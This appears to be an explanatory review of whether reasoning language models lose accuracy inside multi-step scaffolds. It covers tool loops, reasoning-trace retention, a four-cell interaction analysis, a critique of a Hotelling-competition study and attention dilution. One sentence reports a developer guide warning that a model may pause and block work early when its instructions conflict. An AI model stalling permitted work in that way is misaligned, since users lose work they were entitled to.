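# Why reasoning language models may do worse inside multi-step scaffolds

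## Reasoning models, scaffolds and what counts as a loss

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before its answer. A scaffold is everything outside the model that structures its work, including prompted phases, tool loops, roles, critique rounds and memory. Coding agents and research assistants commonly combine a reasoning model with a scaffold.

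Reasoning models and scaffolds both add intermediate steps between a question and its answer. Some studies find that reasoning models lose accuracy inside a scaffold, while others find that the two help each other. The disagreement is partly about how models behave and partly due to the word "loss", which covers at least three different comparisons.

### From prompted steps to trained ones

Intermediate steps began as a prompting technique. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) placed a few worked examples before the question to be answered. An ordinary example would ask how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3, then give only the answer, 11. Their examples also included the steps, that two cans of 3 make 6 and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then wrote out its own steps for the new question. With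 eight such examples, PaLM 540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, set a new record on GSM8K, a benchmark of math word problems. Only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more improved. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with answer-only examples.

Two of their controls help explain the gain. In one, the model printed a row of dots as long as the equation the problem needed. In the other, it wrote its chain of thought after the answer. In both cases, accuracy was about the same as with the plain prompt. The gain therefore depended on writing out meaningful steps before the answer, and extra tokens alone did not produce it.

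Reasoning models learn those steps in training instead of taking them from the prompt. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model, using a template that asked for reasoning and then an answer, each between its own markers. They rewarded correct final answers and the right format, and supplied no example chains of reasoning. During training, the model's responses grew longer and began to include checks, reconsiderations and alternative approaches. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The text of this internal reasoning is called the reasoning trace. Nobody wrote the procedure it follows, which matters when a scaffold adds its own procedure.

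Some models have a thinking mode, a setting that turns internal reasoning on or off. For Qwen3, a family of open-weight models, Alibaba's developers fine-tuned the flagship models on a mixture of examples with and without reasoning, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Turning thinking off puts an empty reasoning block at the start of the response, and the model has learned to go straight to the answer after an empty block, according to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026). Researchers can therefore compare the two modes using the same weights, so the results don't reflect differences in size or general knowledge.

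The strongest commercial models no longer offer this switch. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models that reject requests to disable thinking. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra similarly rejects the reasoning effort setting "none". Experimenters can only compare more reasoning with less on such models, so clean on-off tests have to use open-weight models, or older and smaller commercial ones.

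### Three kinds of scaffold

The lightest kind of scaffold is a prompt that prescribes phases within one call to the model. In *Scaffolding the Strategist*, Singh (2026) asked models questions about Hotelling's model of competition, in which firms choose positions along a line and then set prices. One version of the prompt required three phases in a single response: state the principles, generate predictions, then decide.

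A tool loop spreads a task over many model calls. A program sends the model the task and a list of tools, the model replies with a request to use one, and the program runs the tool and sends back the result. This repeats until the model gives a final answer. A coding agent, for instance, runs the tests, reads the failure, edits a file and runs the tests again. The best-known form is ReAct, a prompting pattern that alternates thought, action and observation.

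The third kind of scaffold divides the work among several roles or agents. One call might draft a proof, a second might check it for errors, and a third might rewrite it. All three calls can go to the same model with different instructions.

A harness is a scaffold that ships as complete software, such as a coding agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for any code that wraps around a model. Its functions include constructing prompts, calling tools and managing state.

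Over time developers have moved much of this structure into the model. Sang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pipelines*, put the change in two formulas. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the model's policy, meaning the probabilities with which a model with parameters $\theta$ produces each possible output. In a pipeline-based agent, handwritten logic acts on that policy to yield the action $a$:

$$a = f_{\text{pipeline}}(\pi_\theta)$$

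In a model-native agent the two policies coincide, $\pi_{\text{agent}} \equiv \pi_\theta$, because the model has been trained to plan, call tools and manage its memory. This equality is an idealization, since some program still has to run the tools, but the model now chooses the next step.

*Agent Models* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes systems by that choice. In a scripted workflow, a preset rule triggers the switch from thought to action, whereas the paper's "agent models" learn when to switch. On open-domain questions that required web-style search, the trained models completed more tasks than ReAct-based workflows. However, their training used 20,000 multi-step questions, so the gain may come as much from practice as from the absence of a script. Vendors' advice has also moved away from scripting. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide from mid-2026, recommends a clear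 goal, strong constraints and a defined output "without prescribing every intermediate step".

### One task through a tool loop

Calls to a language model are stateless, meaning the model retains nothing from one call to the next. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) points out that the context (the whole text that the program sends with a call) must therefore carry enough of the history for the next decision. In an example from Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, a user asks what the total revenue is from 150 units at $50 each and how it compares with average monthly revenue. The model has a calculator and a database.

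| Call | What the context holds | What the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool list and the user's question | Trace 1 (multiply first, then check the database); calculator request |
| 2 | All of the above, plus the result 7,500 | Trace 2 (now look up the average); database request |
| 3 | All of the above, plus the result 5,200 | Trace 3 (7,500 is 44% higher); final answer |

By the third call, the input contains the original question, two reasoning traces, two tool requests and two results. In a long coding task, the input can keep growing this way for hundreds of steps. The table assumes that the model reasons between tool calls and that the program keeps the traces. If the program deletes them, the third call still contains both numbers but not the plan that led to them.

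DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI now keep reasoning traces for longer than they used to. DeepSeek-R1's scheme discarded the trace as soon as a second round of messages arrived. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a later model, this forced the model to reason through the entire problem again at every tool call. V3.2 keeps its traces until a new user message arrives. Its successor, V4, keeps them across user messages when tools are in use but still discards them in ordinary conversation (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). Anthropic's recent models keep traces from all earlier turns by default, while most of its older models kept only those from the current turn. OpenAI made the same change to its default with GPT-5.6.

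Some evidence suggests that keeping traces helps. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports consistent gains from keeping earlier traces instead of removing them, with the largest gains in deep search and software engineering. In *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to reason between tool calls, the variant that kept traces did better on all seven benchmarks. MiniMax designed its model around retained traces, so removing them may partly test how well the model handles an unfamiliar format.

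The rule can also delete traces in the middle of a task. *DeepSeek-V3.2* warns that some harnesses, including Roo Code and Terminus, pass tool results back as user messages. Because user messages trigger deletion, the model may lose its traces at every step, and the developers recommend non-thinking models for those harnesses. Anyone who tested V3.2 only in Terminus could find that thinking brought little benefit and attribute this to the reasoning itself rather than to how the harness labels tool results.

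### Three claims and four cells

People who say that reasoning models "do worse in scaffolds" may mean any of the following:

1. Thinking hurts inside a scaffold: with the scaffold in place, the model scores lower with thinking on than with thinking off.
2. A scaffold hurts a reasoning model: with thinking on, the model scores lower with the scaffold than without it.
3. A scaffold helps a reasoning model less than it helps an ordinary one.

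The first matters to someone who already runs an agent and wonders whether to pay for thinking. The second matters to someone with a reasoning model who wonders whether to build an agent around it. Neither needs to care much about the third, which is a claim about how the two ingredients combine. A single experiment can test all three. The four-cell comparison runs the same tasks with thinking on and off, each with and without the scaffold. Let $A_{ts}$ be accuracy, where $t$ is 1 with thinking on and 0 with it off, and $s$ is 1 with the scaffold and 0 without. Claim 1 is then $A_{11} < A_{01}$, and claim 2 is $A_{11} < A_{10}$. Claim 3 needs all four cells. It says that the interaction, the scaffold's effect with thinking on minus its effect with thinking off, is negative:

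$$I = (A_{11} - A_{10}) - (A_{01} - A_{00}) < 0$$

Here is a case with invented numbers, in percent:

| | No scaffold | Scaffold | Scaffold's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Thinking on | 70 | 75 | +5 |

Claim 1 is false because 75 is higher than 60. Claim 2 is also false, because the scaffold raises the reasoning model's score from 70 to 75. Claim 3 is true, because the interaction is 5 − 20 = −15 points. A headline about a "negative interaction" would therefore be accurate, even though using the reasoning model with the scaffold is the best of the four options.

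If both scaffold scores were 10 points lower, at 50 and 65, the interaction would still be −15, but the scaffold would lower the reasoning model's score by 5 points, making claim 2 true. Readers therefore need all four scores, not just the interaction, to tell whether anyone should remove the scaffold. If the table's original scores changed only in the thinking-off score with the scaffold, from 60 to 80, claim 1 would be true and claim 2 would still be false. The scaffold would still help the reasoning model, but the model would score higher in the scaffold with thinking off.

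Rearranging the formula gives $I = (A_{11} - A_{01}) - (A_{10} - A_{00})$, which is thinking's effect inside the scaffold minus its effect outside. Claim 3 therefore follows from claim 2 if the scaffold helps with thinking off, and from claim 1 if thinking helps without the scaffold. Claim 3 implies neither claim 1 nor claim 2, so evidence for it supports the least, though it is the easiest to find.

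Whether a scaffold helps a reasoning model less may even depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a scaffold raises accuracy from 50% to 70% with thinking off and from 90% to 96% with thinking on. The gain is 20 points with thinking off and 6 with thinking on, an interaction of −14 points. But the scaffold removes 40% of the errors with thinking off and 60% with thinking on, so by that measure it helps the reasoning model more. A model that already scores 90% can gain at most 10 points, so a scaffold tends to look less useful on it when gains are measured in points.

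Chance is another problem. A rerun, meaning the same model in the same scaffold on the same tasks with nothing changed, can give a different score, because models usually pick their tokens partly at random. The interaction inherits the noise of all four cells. With 100 tasks per cell, and treating the cells as independent, its standard error in the table above is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4 \cdot 0.6 + 0.6 \cdot 0.4 + 0.7 \cdot 0.3 + 0.75 \cdot 0.25}{100}} \approx 0.094$$

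or 9.4 points. An interaction of −15 is then only 1.6 standard errors from zero, short of the usual threshold of about two.

Singh crossed scaffolds with two separate models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, which may differ in much besides reasoning. Turning thinking on and off in a single model avoids this problem. A token limit can also produce a loss by itself. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that Qwen3.5-27B, with output capped at 512 tokens, scored 95.5% on GSM8K with thinking off and 18.4% with thinking on. The cap cut off 99.3% of the thinking-mode responses. The same cap on each call in a scaffold could easily make claim 1 come out true, but the result would not be evidence of how reasoning and scaffolds combine.

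### Five views

Researchers and developers have put forward four explanations for a loss, and a case that no general loss exists.

- A scaffold's prescribed steps conflict with the procedure that the model learned in training.
- Traces and scaffold text lengthen the context and cause attention dilution, the fall in the attention weight on relevant text (how strongly the model draws on it) as more text competes for it.
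- Reasoning models are prone to overthinking, which means relying on internal reasoning where acting or asking would have supplied the missing information.
- Losses come from a poor fit between a particular model and a particular scaffold, and a better match would remove them.
- Reasoning and scaffolds mostly add to each other, and the reported losses are exceptions or products of how researchers measured them.

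## The view that imposed steps conflict with the model's own reasoning

According to the conflict view, a reasoning model inside a scaffold has to follow both its own learned procedure and the scaffold's steps, and reconciling the two makes it less accurate.

Singh gives the fullest statement of this view. An ordinary model answers without deliberating first, so a scaffold can help by adding deliberation. A reasoning model already deliberates, so a scaffold that repeats this work makes the model reconcile two structures, and it does worse. A scaffold that organizes the model's deliberation can still help. Singh therefore advises designers to provide what a model lacks and not to duplicate what it has. On this view, only scaffolds that duplicate a reasoning model's deliberation should hurt it.

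### The Hotelling study

Singh tested this with questions about Hotelling's model of competition, in which two firms choose locations and then prices. Solving it requires backward induction, which means working out the prices that would follow from each pair of locations, then choosing locations with those prices in mind. The answers can be counterintuitive. For example, when customers' travel costs grow with the square of distance, the firms do best far apart, not near the center as one might expect.

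Five of the eight questions required deductions from stated premises. In one, a café's cost per drink rises from zero to $10 while its rival's stays at zero, and the model must work out what happens to prices, locations and market shares. The other three required explanations of data, such as inferring an unseen rival's location and prices from one's own sales alone.

GPT-4.1-mini, an ordinary model, and GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, answered every question under five conditions. Each question came in three wordings, and each model answered each wording three times, for a total of 720 answers. GPT-5.2 graded the conclusion and the reasoning of each answer from 0 to 10, and Singh averaged the two grades. Singh also graded 180 answers by hand and agreed exactly with GPT-5.2 on 176.

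One condition was the bare question. The other four added a scaffold:

- Commitment: the model first states one to three principles, which bind its answer. The program carries them into later questions, and the model may depart from them only by arguing openly for a change.
- Contradiction check: after a group of questions, a new message asks the model to extract the main claim from each answer and compare every pair. If it finds a contradiction, another message asks for the smallest revision that removes it.
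- Separation: the model goes through the three phases of principles, predictions and decision, without using the problem's numbers in the first or adding new reasoning in the last.
- Stress test: a second message returns the model's answer and asks it to rate its assumptions, look for conditions under which the opposite would hold, and decide whether to revise.

Without a scaffold, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 6.25 and GPT-5-mini 6.55. The scaffolds changed those averages as follows:

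| Scaffold | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Difference between the effects | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | +0.21 | −0.63 | −0.84 | 0.040 |
| Contradiction check | −0.27 | −0.76 | −0.49 | 0.088 |
| Separation | −0.40 | +0.31 | +0.71 | 0.002 |
| Stress test | −0.57 | −1.47 | −0.90 | 0.038 |

Commitment was enough to reverse the models' ranking, with GPT-4.1-mini scoring 6.46 and GPT-5-mini 5.92. Singh attributes the loss to interference from duplicated deliberation, and the gain under separation to organizing that deliberation. The stress test hurt performance the most, especially on questions the models had answered well. Singh suggests that self-criticism led the models to doubt correct answers, and that longer deliberation gives them more chances to do so.

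### How much the scores can show

The study compares four scaffolds using only eight questions. A common correction for four comparisons lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125. At that threshold, the difference between the models remains significant only for separation, the scaffold that did not hurt the reasoning model.

Even that result depends heavily on GPT-4.1-mini, which did worse with separation on all eight questions. GPT-5-mini did better on six and worse on two. A paired test on its published question scores gives t ≈ 1.8 and p ≈ 0.11, which is too weak to establish that separation helped it. The evidence for a loss under the stress test is stronger, with a p-value of 0.001 for GPT-5-mini alone that remains significant after the correction.

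The finding that stress-test losses are larger on easier questions should be discounted somewhat, because Singh correlated each loss with the baseline score used to calculate it. A baseline that is too high by chance makes the later fall look larger, which produces some correlation even when difficulty has no effect, and high scores also have more room to fall.

The results on one question count against the conflict view. The models had to tell from market data whether travel costs grew with distance or with its square. GPT-5-mini often ran the right diagnostic and then chose the wrong answer, averaging 4.22 against GPT-4.1-mini's 8.61. Commitment raised GPT-5-mini's score to 5.16. Singh suggests that committing to a framework early kept the model from drifting later. If so, an imposed step can correct the learned procedure when that procedure goes wrong. Leaving this question out lowers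 the p-value for commitment to 0.0008, but Singh rightly kept it in the main analysis, because the reason to consider dropping it was its result.

A deeper problem is that the line between duplicating the model's reasoning and organizing it is unclear. Commitment and separation both begin by asking for principles, and both require the answer to follow from them. Separation also demands predictions with derivations, so it prescribes more of the reasoning and could as easily count as the duplicating scaffold. If the results had been reversed, the same theory could have explained them with the labels swapped. A fair test would have to label the scaffolds before anyone saw the scores.

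Commitment also carries principles from one question to the next, unlike separation, and this difference has little to do with duplication. A principle that suits equal competitors may mislead the model once one competitor's costs rise. GPT-5-mini's largest loss under commitment, 1.73 points, came on the question about unequal costs. Inherited mistakes could explain the loss without any clash between reasoning procedures, as could the longer prompt if it dilutes attention. Separation also hurt GPT-5-mini on this question, which Singh attributes to price and location depending on each other and being hard to divide into phases.

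None of the scaffolds was an agent loop, and no tool returned new information. Separation uses a single call, commitment uses one call per question, and the contradiction check and stress test add follow-up messages. Under the separation prompt, the model is supposed to state principles without looking ahead to the question's details, but the question is in the same prompt. A reasoning model writes its trace before its visible response, so it can solve the question in the trace before writing the first phase. The phases may then shape the written answer more than the reasoning behind it. Singh's evidence is limited to scores for finished answers, so it can't establish whether GPT-5-mini reconciled two procedures or did something else.

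Using two separate models also leaves the cause uncertain, because any difference in their training could change how they respond to a demand for binding principles.

Singh also claims that separation closes the gap between knowing what to do and doing it. For the three questions about explaining data, GPT-5.2 also graded whether each answer identified the right principle and whether it carried it out correctly. Without a scaffold, GPT-5-mini identified the principle in 37.0% of answers and carried it out correctly in 18.5%. Under separation, both figures were 25.9%, which Singh describes as a fully closed gap, but the study's table still lists a gap of 14.8%.

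The figures are compatible if the listed gap counts individual answers. Each model gave 27 answers in each condition. Under separation, seven answers identified the right principle and seven executed correctly, but four of the first group failed in execution and four of the second had the wrong principle. The two rates became equal partly because the model identified fewer correct principles than before, while correct executions rose only from five to seven. The contradiction check produced an even smaller gap, 7.4%, but mainly because GPT-5-mini identified the right principle in only 14.8% of its answers.

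### The comparison with verbal overshadowing

Singh compares the loss under commitment with verbal overshadowing, a psychological finding that putting something into words can impair performance on tasks that rely on nonverbal processing. In experiments that Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler published in 1990, people who described a face they had seen were later worse at recognizing it. Singh also cites 1991 work by Timothy Wilson and Schooler in which people who analyzed their reasons for a preference made poorer judgments. The common idea is that explicit reasoning can displace a process that was working well without it.

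The comparison to verbal overshadowing illustrates that more deliberation isn't always better, but it fits reasoning models poorly. Recognizing a face depends on visual memory, which is hard to put into words. A reasoning model's trace is already text, so stating principles doesn't move the model from a wordless process to a verbal one. The Hotelling questions also call for algebra and inference, which written steps usually help. If anything, the effect should be stronger in GPT-4.1-mini, which has no trace, yet that model gained from commitment. Separation requires even more explicit statement than commitment, and GPT-5-mini's average rose under it. Verbal overshadowing is therefore at most an analogy for the result and lends little support to the proposed mechanism.

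### Interference in models without trained reasoning

Imposed steps also hurt models that have no trained reasoning procedure, which counts against the view that the steps do harm by clashing with one. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model without trained reasoning, with all 32 on/off combinations of five scaffold components: planning instructions, tool use, memory, step-by-step formatting and self-reflection.

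On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia passages, the model did best with tools alone. Liu measured performance by F1, which scores the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one from 0 to 1. Over ten runs of 100 questions each, the model averaged 0.233 with tools alone and 0.177 with all five components (p = 0.023). Adding self-reflection to tools lowered the score to 0.193.

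The best combination on GSM8K had more components. Tools, step-by-step formatting and reflection together reached 43% accuracy, compared with 22% for tools alone. When Liu added planning and memory, for all five components, accuracy fell to 24% and the same model lost most of that gain. These figures come from a single run of 100 questions, and picking the best of 32 combinations favors lucky ones. The HotpotQA comparison is more reliable because Liu repeated it, and the difference remained without the run that first revealed it (p = 0.046).

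Much of the loss that Liu calls cross-component interference may come from one or two unhelpful components, with no special conflict between them. A statistical model that gives each component a fixed positive or negative effect explained 91.6% of the variation in the HotpotQA scores. Including a term for every pair of components made its predictions for left-out combinations worse. Adding planning lowered scores by an average of 0.029 on HotpotQA and 0.057 on GSM8K.

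Liu also tried to rule out prompt length as the cause by replacing components with meaningless text of the same length. Two real components scored 0.198, and the padding that replaced them scored 0.031. But the bare prompt, without tools, scored 0.047, so the padding seems to have replaced the tools as well. If so, the result shows that tools matter on HotpotQA, but not that extra length is harmless. Liu doesn't confirm any mechanism, and another possible cause is the limit of 256 new tokens per step, which any plan or reflection has to share with the rest of the work.

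These results make a drop in score after adding steps weaker evidence that the steps clashed with the model's trained reasoning. They don't refute the conflict view, since a reasoning model could suffer from both ordinary interference and a clash. If the view is right, the loss should be larger with thinking on than with thinking off. Liu did not test this, and 256 tokens are too few for a long reasoning trace.

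The extra components did less harm on the more capable models, which fits poorly with the view that such models tolerate scaffolds less. The best combination beat the full set by 32% on Llama-3.1-8B and by 19% on the 70-billion-parameter version. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about the same with tools alone (0.396) as with all five components (0.398). However, Liu ran the two larger models only once each, and the gap on the 70-billion-parameter model was not statistically significant.

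### What step-by-step prompts still add

A useless instruction is easy to confuse with a harmful one when it asks for something the model already does. The simplest example is "think step by step", whose measured benefit has fallen as models have improved. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of this fall to how researchers measure the benefit.

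The gain from a step-by-step prompt is the model's accuracy with the prompt minus its accuracy when it answers directly. Most studies get the direct answer by asking for it or by giving no instruction about reasoning, but many models write out their reasoning anyway. Ariel and colleagues compared these requested answers with forced ones, where they wrote the start of the answer themselves and let the model add at most 16 tokens. They tested Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, on 398 competition mathematics problems. The model still wrote a long response to 79% of the problems when asked for only the answer. The step-by-step prompt raised accuracy by 2.7 points over the requested answers and by 16.0 points over the forced ones.

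Written steps therefore still helped Qwen4-Max, but the instruction added little because the model mostly wrote those steps without it. This overlap partly supports the conflict view, but it did not lower accuracy. The test was run with thinking off, so it doesn't show what happens when a long trace precedes the prompted steps.

The same study shows how a prompt can lower scores by suppressing reasoning. Before each GSM8K question, Ariel and colleagues showed the models five example questions with only their answers. Average accuracy was 5.67 points lower than with requested answers, but 2.87 points higher than with forced answers. The examples cut the share of long responses from 43.7% to 4.0%, so the models lost reasoning they would otherwise have written. A scaffold with a strict output format could lower accuracy in a similar way, through too little reasoning rather than two competing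 lines of it.

Several studies report losses from step-by-step prompts on newer models. *Structural Anchors and Reasoning Fragility* (2026) found that GPT-5 models consistently did worse at writing code when a prompt asked them to reason first. It proposes that their training already lets them go straight from a clear specification to code. This explanation resembles Singh's argument, but it remains a guess because the study had to leave these models out of its analysis of how the code took shape. OpenAI does not expose the token-level data that the analysis needs.

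*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared a plain step-by-step prompt with a more elaborate one that added rules against common errors. GPT-4o scored 97% with the rules and 93% without them, while GPT-5 scored 94.00% with them and 96.36% without. The GPT-4o comparison used only 100 questions, so its gain amounts to four answers, about 1.3 standard errors if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. The loss on GPT-5 is more credible because it came from the full benchmark. But the prompt that worked better for GPT-5 also asked for steps, so the loss came from the added rules.

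The effect of step-by-step prompts also varies between reasoning models. On a planning task in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), they helped GPT-5-Thinking but hurt GPT-5-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Singh's study used GPT-5-mini as its reasoning model, so some of its result may be specific to that model. With the prompts, GPT-5-mini much more often declined to give a solution or asked for clarification, which does not necessarily mean that it confused the prompted steps with its own. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) argues for the opposite general conclusion, that guidance in the prompt still improves reasoning models' performance and reduces their overthinking.

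### What developers advise

OpenAI and Anthropic have advised against prescribing steps since their early reasoning models. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices* says its o-series models need different prompts from its ordinary GPT models. The Decoder reported that OpenAI recommended high-level guidance for the o-series and told users to avoid the phrase "think step by step". Anthropic's early advice for extended thinking, its models' reasoning mode, was to start with general instructions and add steps only when something went wrong.

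More recent guides mostly keep this advice but allow exceptions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises against step-by-step guidance "unless the exact path matters". It warns that instructions left over from older prompts can add noise, narrow the model's search or make its answers mechanical. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* likewise prefers general instructions, on the grounds that Claude's own reasoning is often better than a plan written by a person, but it still recommends numbered steps when their order or completeness matters. These reasons differ from Singh's because they don't require a conflict between two plans. A poor plan can hurt simply because the model follows it.

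The conflicts that the companies describe are between written instructions. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill file (a file of reusable instructions) may make GPT-6 Astra pause and block work early. It recommends stating which instructions take priority and does not repeat the general warning against step-by-step prompts. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes requests to Claude Code, the company's coding agent, that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude usually worked out what the user wanted, but had to think harder. A developer can find and remove such a contradiction by reading the prompt, but cannot do the same for a clash between the prompt and a procedure the model has learned.

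For models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt (the standing instructions sent with every request) and measured no loss on its coding evaluations. This means the deleted text was unnecessary on those tests. It doesn't mean the text had been lowering scores, although people sometimes cite this sort of result as evidence that scaffolding is harmful. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* does say that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive and can degrade the output, but it gives no figures.

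Some of Anthropic's advice seems to conflict with Singh's results. Anthropic recommends asking most Claude models to check their answers against stated criteria, which it says reliably catches errors in coding and mathematics. The exception is Claude Opus 5, which already checks its work and may check too much if told to. Singh's stress test also had the model check its answer, but by imagining how the answer could be wrong, with no external criterion. Anthropic's finding that separate verifiers with a fresh context tend to outperform self-critique is consistent with the idea that the form of the check matters. When Claude Opus 4.6 thinks too much, Anthropic also suggests telling it to choose an approach and commit to it. That instruction shortens deliberation, whereas Singh's commitment prompt adds principles that later answers must respect.

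A scaffold can also trigger an unrelated safeguard. Anthropic warns that asking Claude Fable 5 to reproduce its internal reasoning in the response can cause a refusal. If the developer has set up a fallback, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. An experimenter who added a "show your reasoning" step could therefore give Fable 5 a lower score for answers that Opus 4.8 wrote.

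## The view that longer contexts spread attention and hide what matters

The dilution view attributes the problem to how much text the model has to read, rather than to what the scaffold tells it to do, as the conflict view does. On this view, as traces and scaffold text accumulate, the question, its constraints and the useful tool results have less influence on what the model writes next, even if the scaffold's steps match the model's own.

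### How attention thins out

Language models draw on earlier text mainly through attention. A model has many attention heads, each of which reads the context separately. For every new token it helps to produce, a head gives each earlier token $j$ a score $z_j$ for relevance. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The head's output is an average of the information stored for each token, using these weights. Suppose one relevant token outscores $n$ competitors by $d$, and the competitors all have the same score $z$. Its weight is then

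$$\alpha = \frac{e^{z+d}}{e^{z+d} + n e^{z}} = \frac{e^d}{e^d + n}$$

With $d = 5$, $e^d$ is about 148. The relevant token's weight is 0.60 with 100 competitors, 0.13 with 1,000 and 0.015 with 10,000. It still outweighs any single competitor by 148 to 1, but 1,000 or more competitors together hold most of the weight. The gap needed for a weight of $\alpha$ among $n$ competitors is $d = \ln n + \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, so $d$ must grow as $\ln n$ to hold the weight constant. To keep a weight of 0.60 while the competitors go from 100 to 10,000, the gap has to rise from 5 to about 9.6.

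*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves a more general version. If the scores stay within fixed bounds, every token's weight eventually shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (Bansal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the relevant token's weight vanishes even if no competitor ties with it, as long as a constant share of the context scores within a fixed distance of it. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) adds that the highest competing score also tends to rise as the number of tokens grows, which can narrow the relevant token's lead even though it needs a wider lead to keep its weight in a longer context.

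### When traces and scaffolds compound

A tool loop raises $n$ with every call, and raises it faster when the model's traces stay in the context. It might seem to follow that scaffolds must hurt reasoning models more than ordinary ones, but the formula doesn't imply this. Take an invented case with $d = 8$ and 1,000 competing tokens in the task itself. A trace adds 2,000 competitors, and the scaffold's instructions and tool results add another 2,000. The relevant token's weight is then:

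| | No scaffold | Scaffold | Scaffold's effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 0.75 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Thinking on, one trace in the scaffold | 0.50 | 0.37 | −0.12 |
| Thinking on, ten traces in the scaffold | 0.50 | 0.11 | −0.38 |

When there is only one reasoning trace, adding a scaffold reduces attention to the relevant text less in the reasoning model than in the ordinary one, because the trace has already drawn much of that attention away. The scaffold causes a larger reduction with thinking on only when it multiplies the traces. Dilution therefore predicts a negative interaction between scaffolding and reasoning mainly in long loops that keep their traces in context, and much less clearly in short scaffolds like Singh's.

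Accuracy may change more abruptly than the attention weight. Bansal and colleagues count a fact as retrieved only if its weight exceeds a threshold, and under such a rule one extra trace could make a model fail where it would have succeeded. But not all added text competes with the relevant token. A trace can restate a fact from the question, giving the model a second copy to use, which may partly explain why MiniMax and *DeepTool* measured gains from keeping traces.

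### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes one attention head, but a model has many in every layer. If one of them keeps its weight on the relevant token, the model may still answer correctly even though the others spread their weight widely.

Training can also sharpen attention. A head scores each earlier token by multiplying its key vector with the current token's query vector. *Sessa* (2026) proves that scaling queries and keys by a common factor $c$ multiplies every gap between scores by $c^2$, which can make attention as sharp as desired at any given length. The 2024 proof still applies to a finished model whose context keeps growing, but it doesn't establish whether trouble starts at ten thousand tokens or ten million. Designers can also build in a correction such as logarithmic query scaling, tested in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026),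 which sharpens attention as the context lengthens, roughly in line with the $\ln n$ requirement.

Many attention heads also place a large share of their weight on a few "sink" tokens, often at the start of the context, whatever the task. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that when sinks take half the weight, the loss does more harm if a million tokens share the rest than if four thousand do.

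Finally, a high attention weight on a token doesn't prove that the token influenced the answer. The information stored for the token may be negligible, or later layers may not use it. To show that attention caused an error, an experimenter would have to change the attention and see whether the answer changes, but the studies below only measure attention.

### Several problems in one query

The extra text in a long context can be the model's own earlier reasoning. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) put several unrelated problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) into one query. The model had to solve them all, but only its answer to the last problem was scored.

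Accuracy on the last problem fell in all five open-weight reasoning models, which ranged from 7 to 120 billion parameters: two of Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 lost less accuracy, but Golikov and colleagues tested these three only with one problem and with four.

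Golikov and colleagues also recorded attention in three of the open models while each solved the last of four problems. Between 10% and 16.5% of the attention weight went to the earlier problems and their solutions, and up to 32.9% went to the system prompt and general instructions. They call this effect intra-query attention dilution and attribute it to a structural limit of standard attention.

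The measurements don't support so strong a conclusion. If all four solutions were equally long, the first three would on average make up about 86% of the problem text in the context while the model worked on the fourth. They received at most 16.5% of the attention weight, so the models mostly disregarded them. Golikov and colleagues don't compare attention in right and wrong answers, so it's unclear whether the attention that did go to earlier solutions caused any harm. They also didn't replace the earlier solutions with filler of the same length, so the drop in performance could come from length, the content of the earlier reasoning or having several tasks at once.

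*REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on 34 models and examined the errors more closely. DeepSeek-R1 scored 81.7% on AIME 2024 with one problem per query and averaged 52.5% with two to five. Skipped questions were among its most common errors. Some smaller models spent most of their reasoning on the first question. These are failures to divide effort among tasks, which can be explained without diluted attention. Raising the output limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens made little difference, so the limit was not the main cause.

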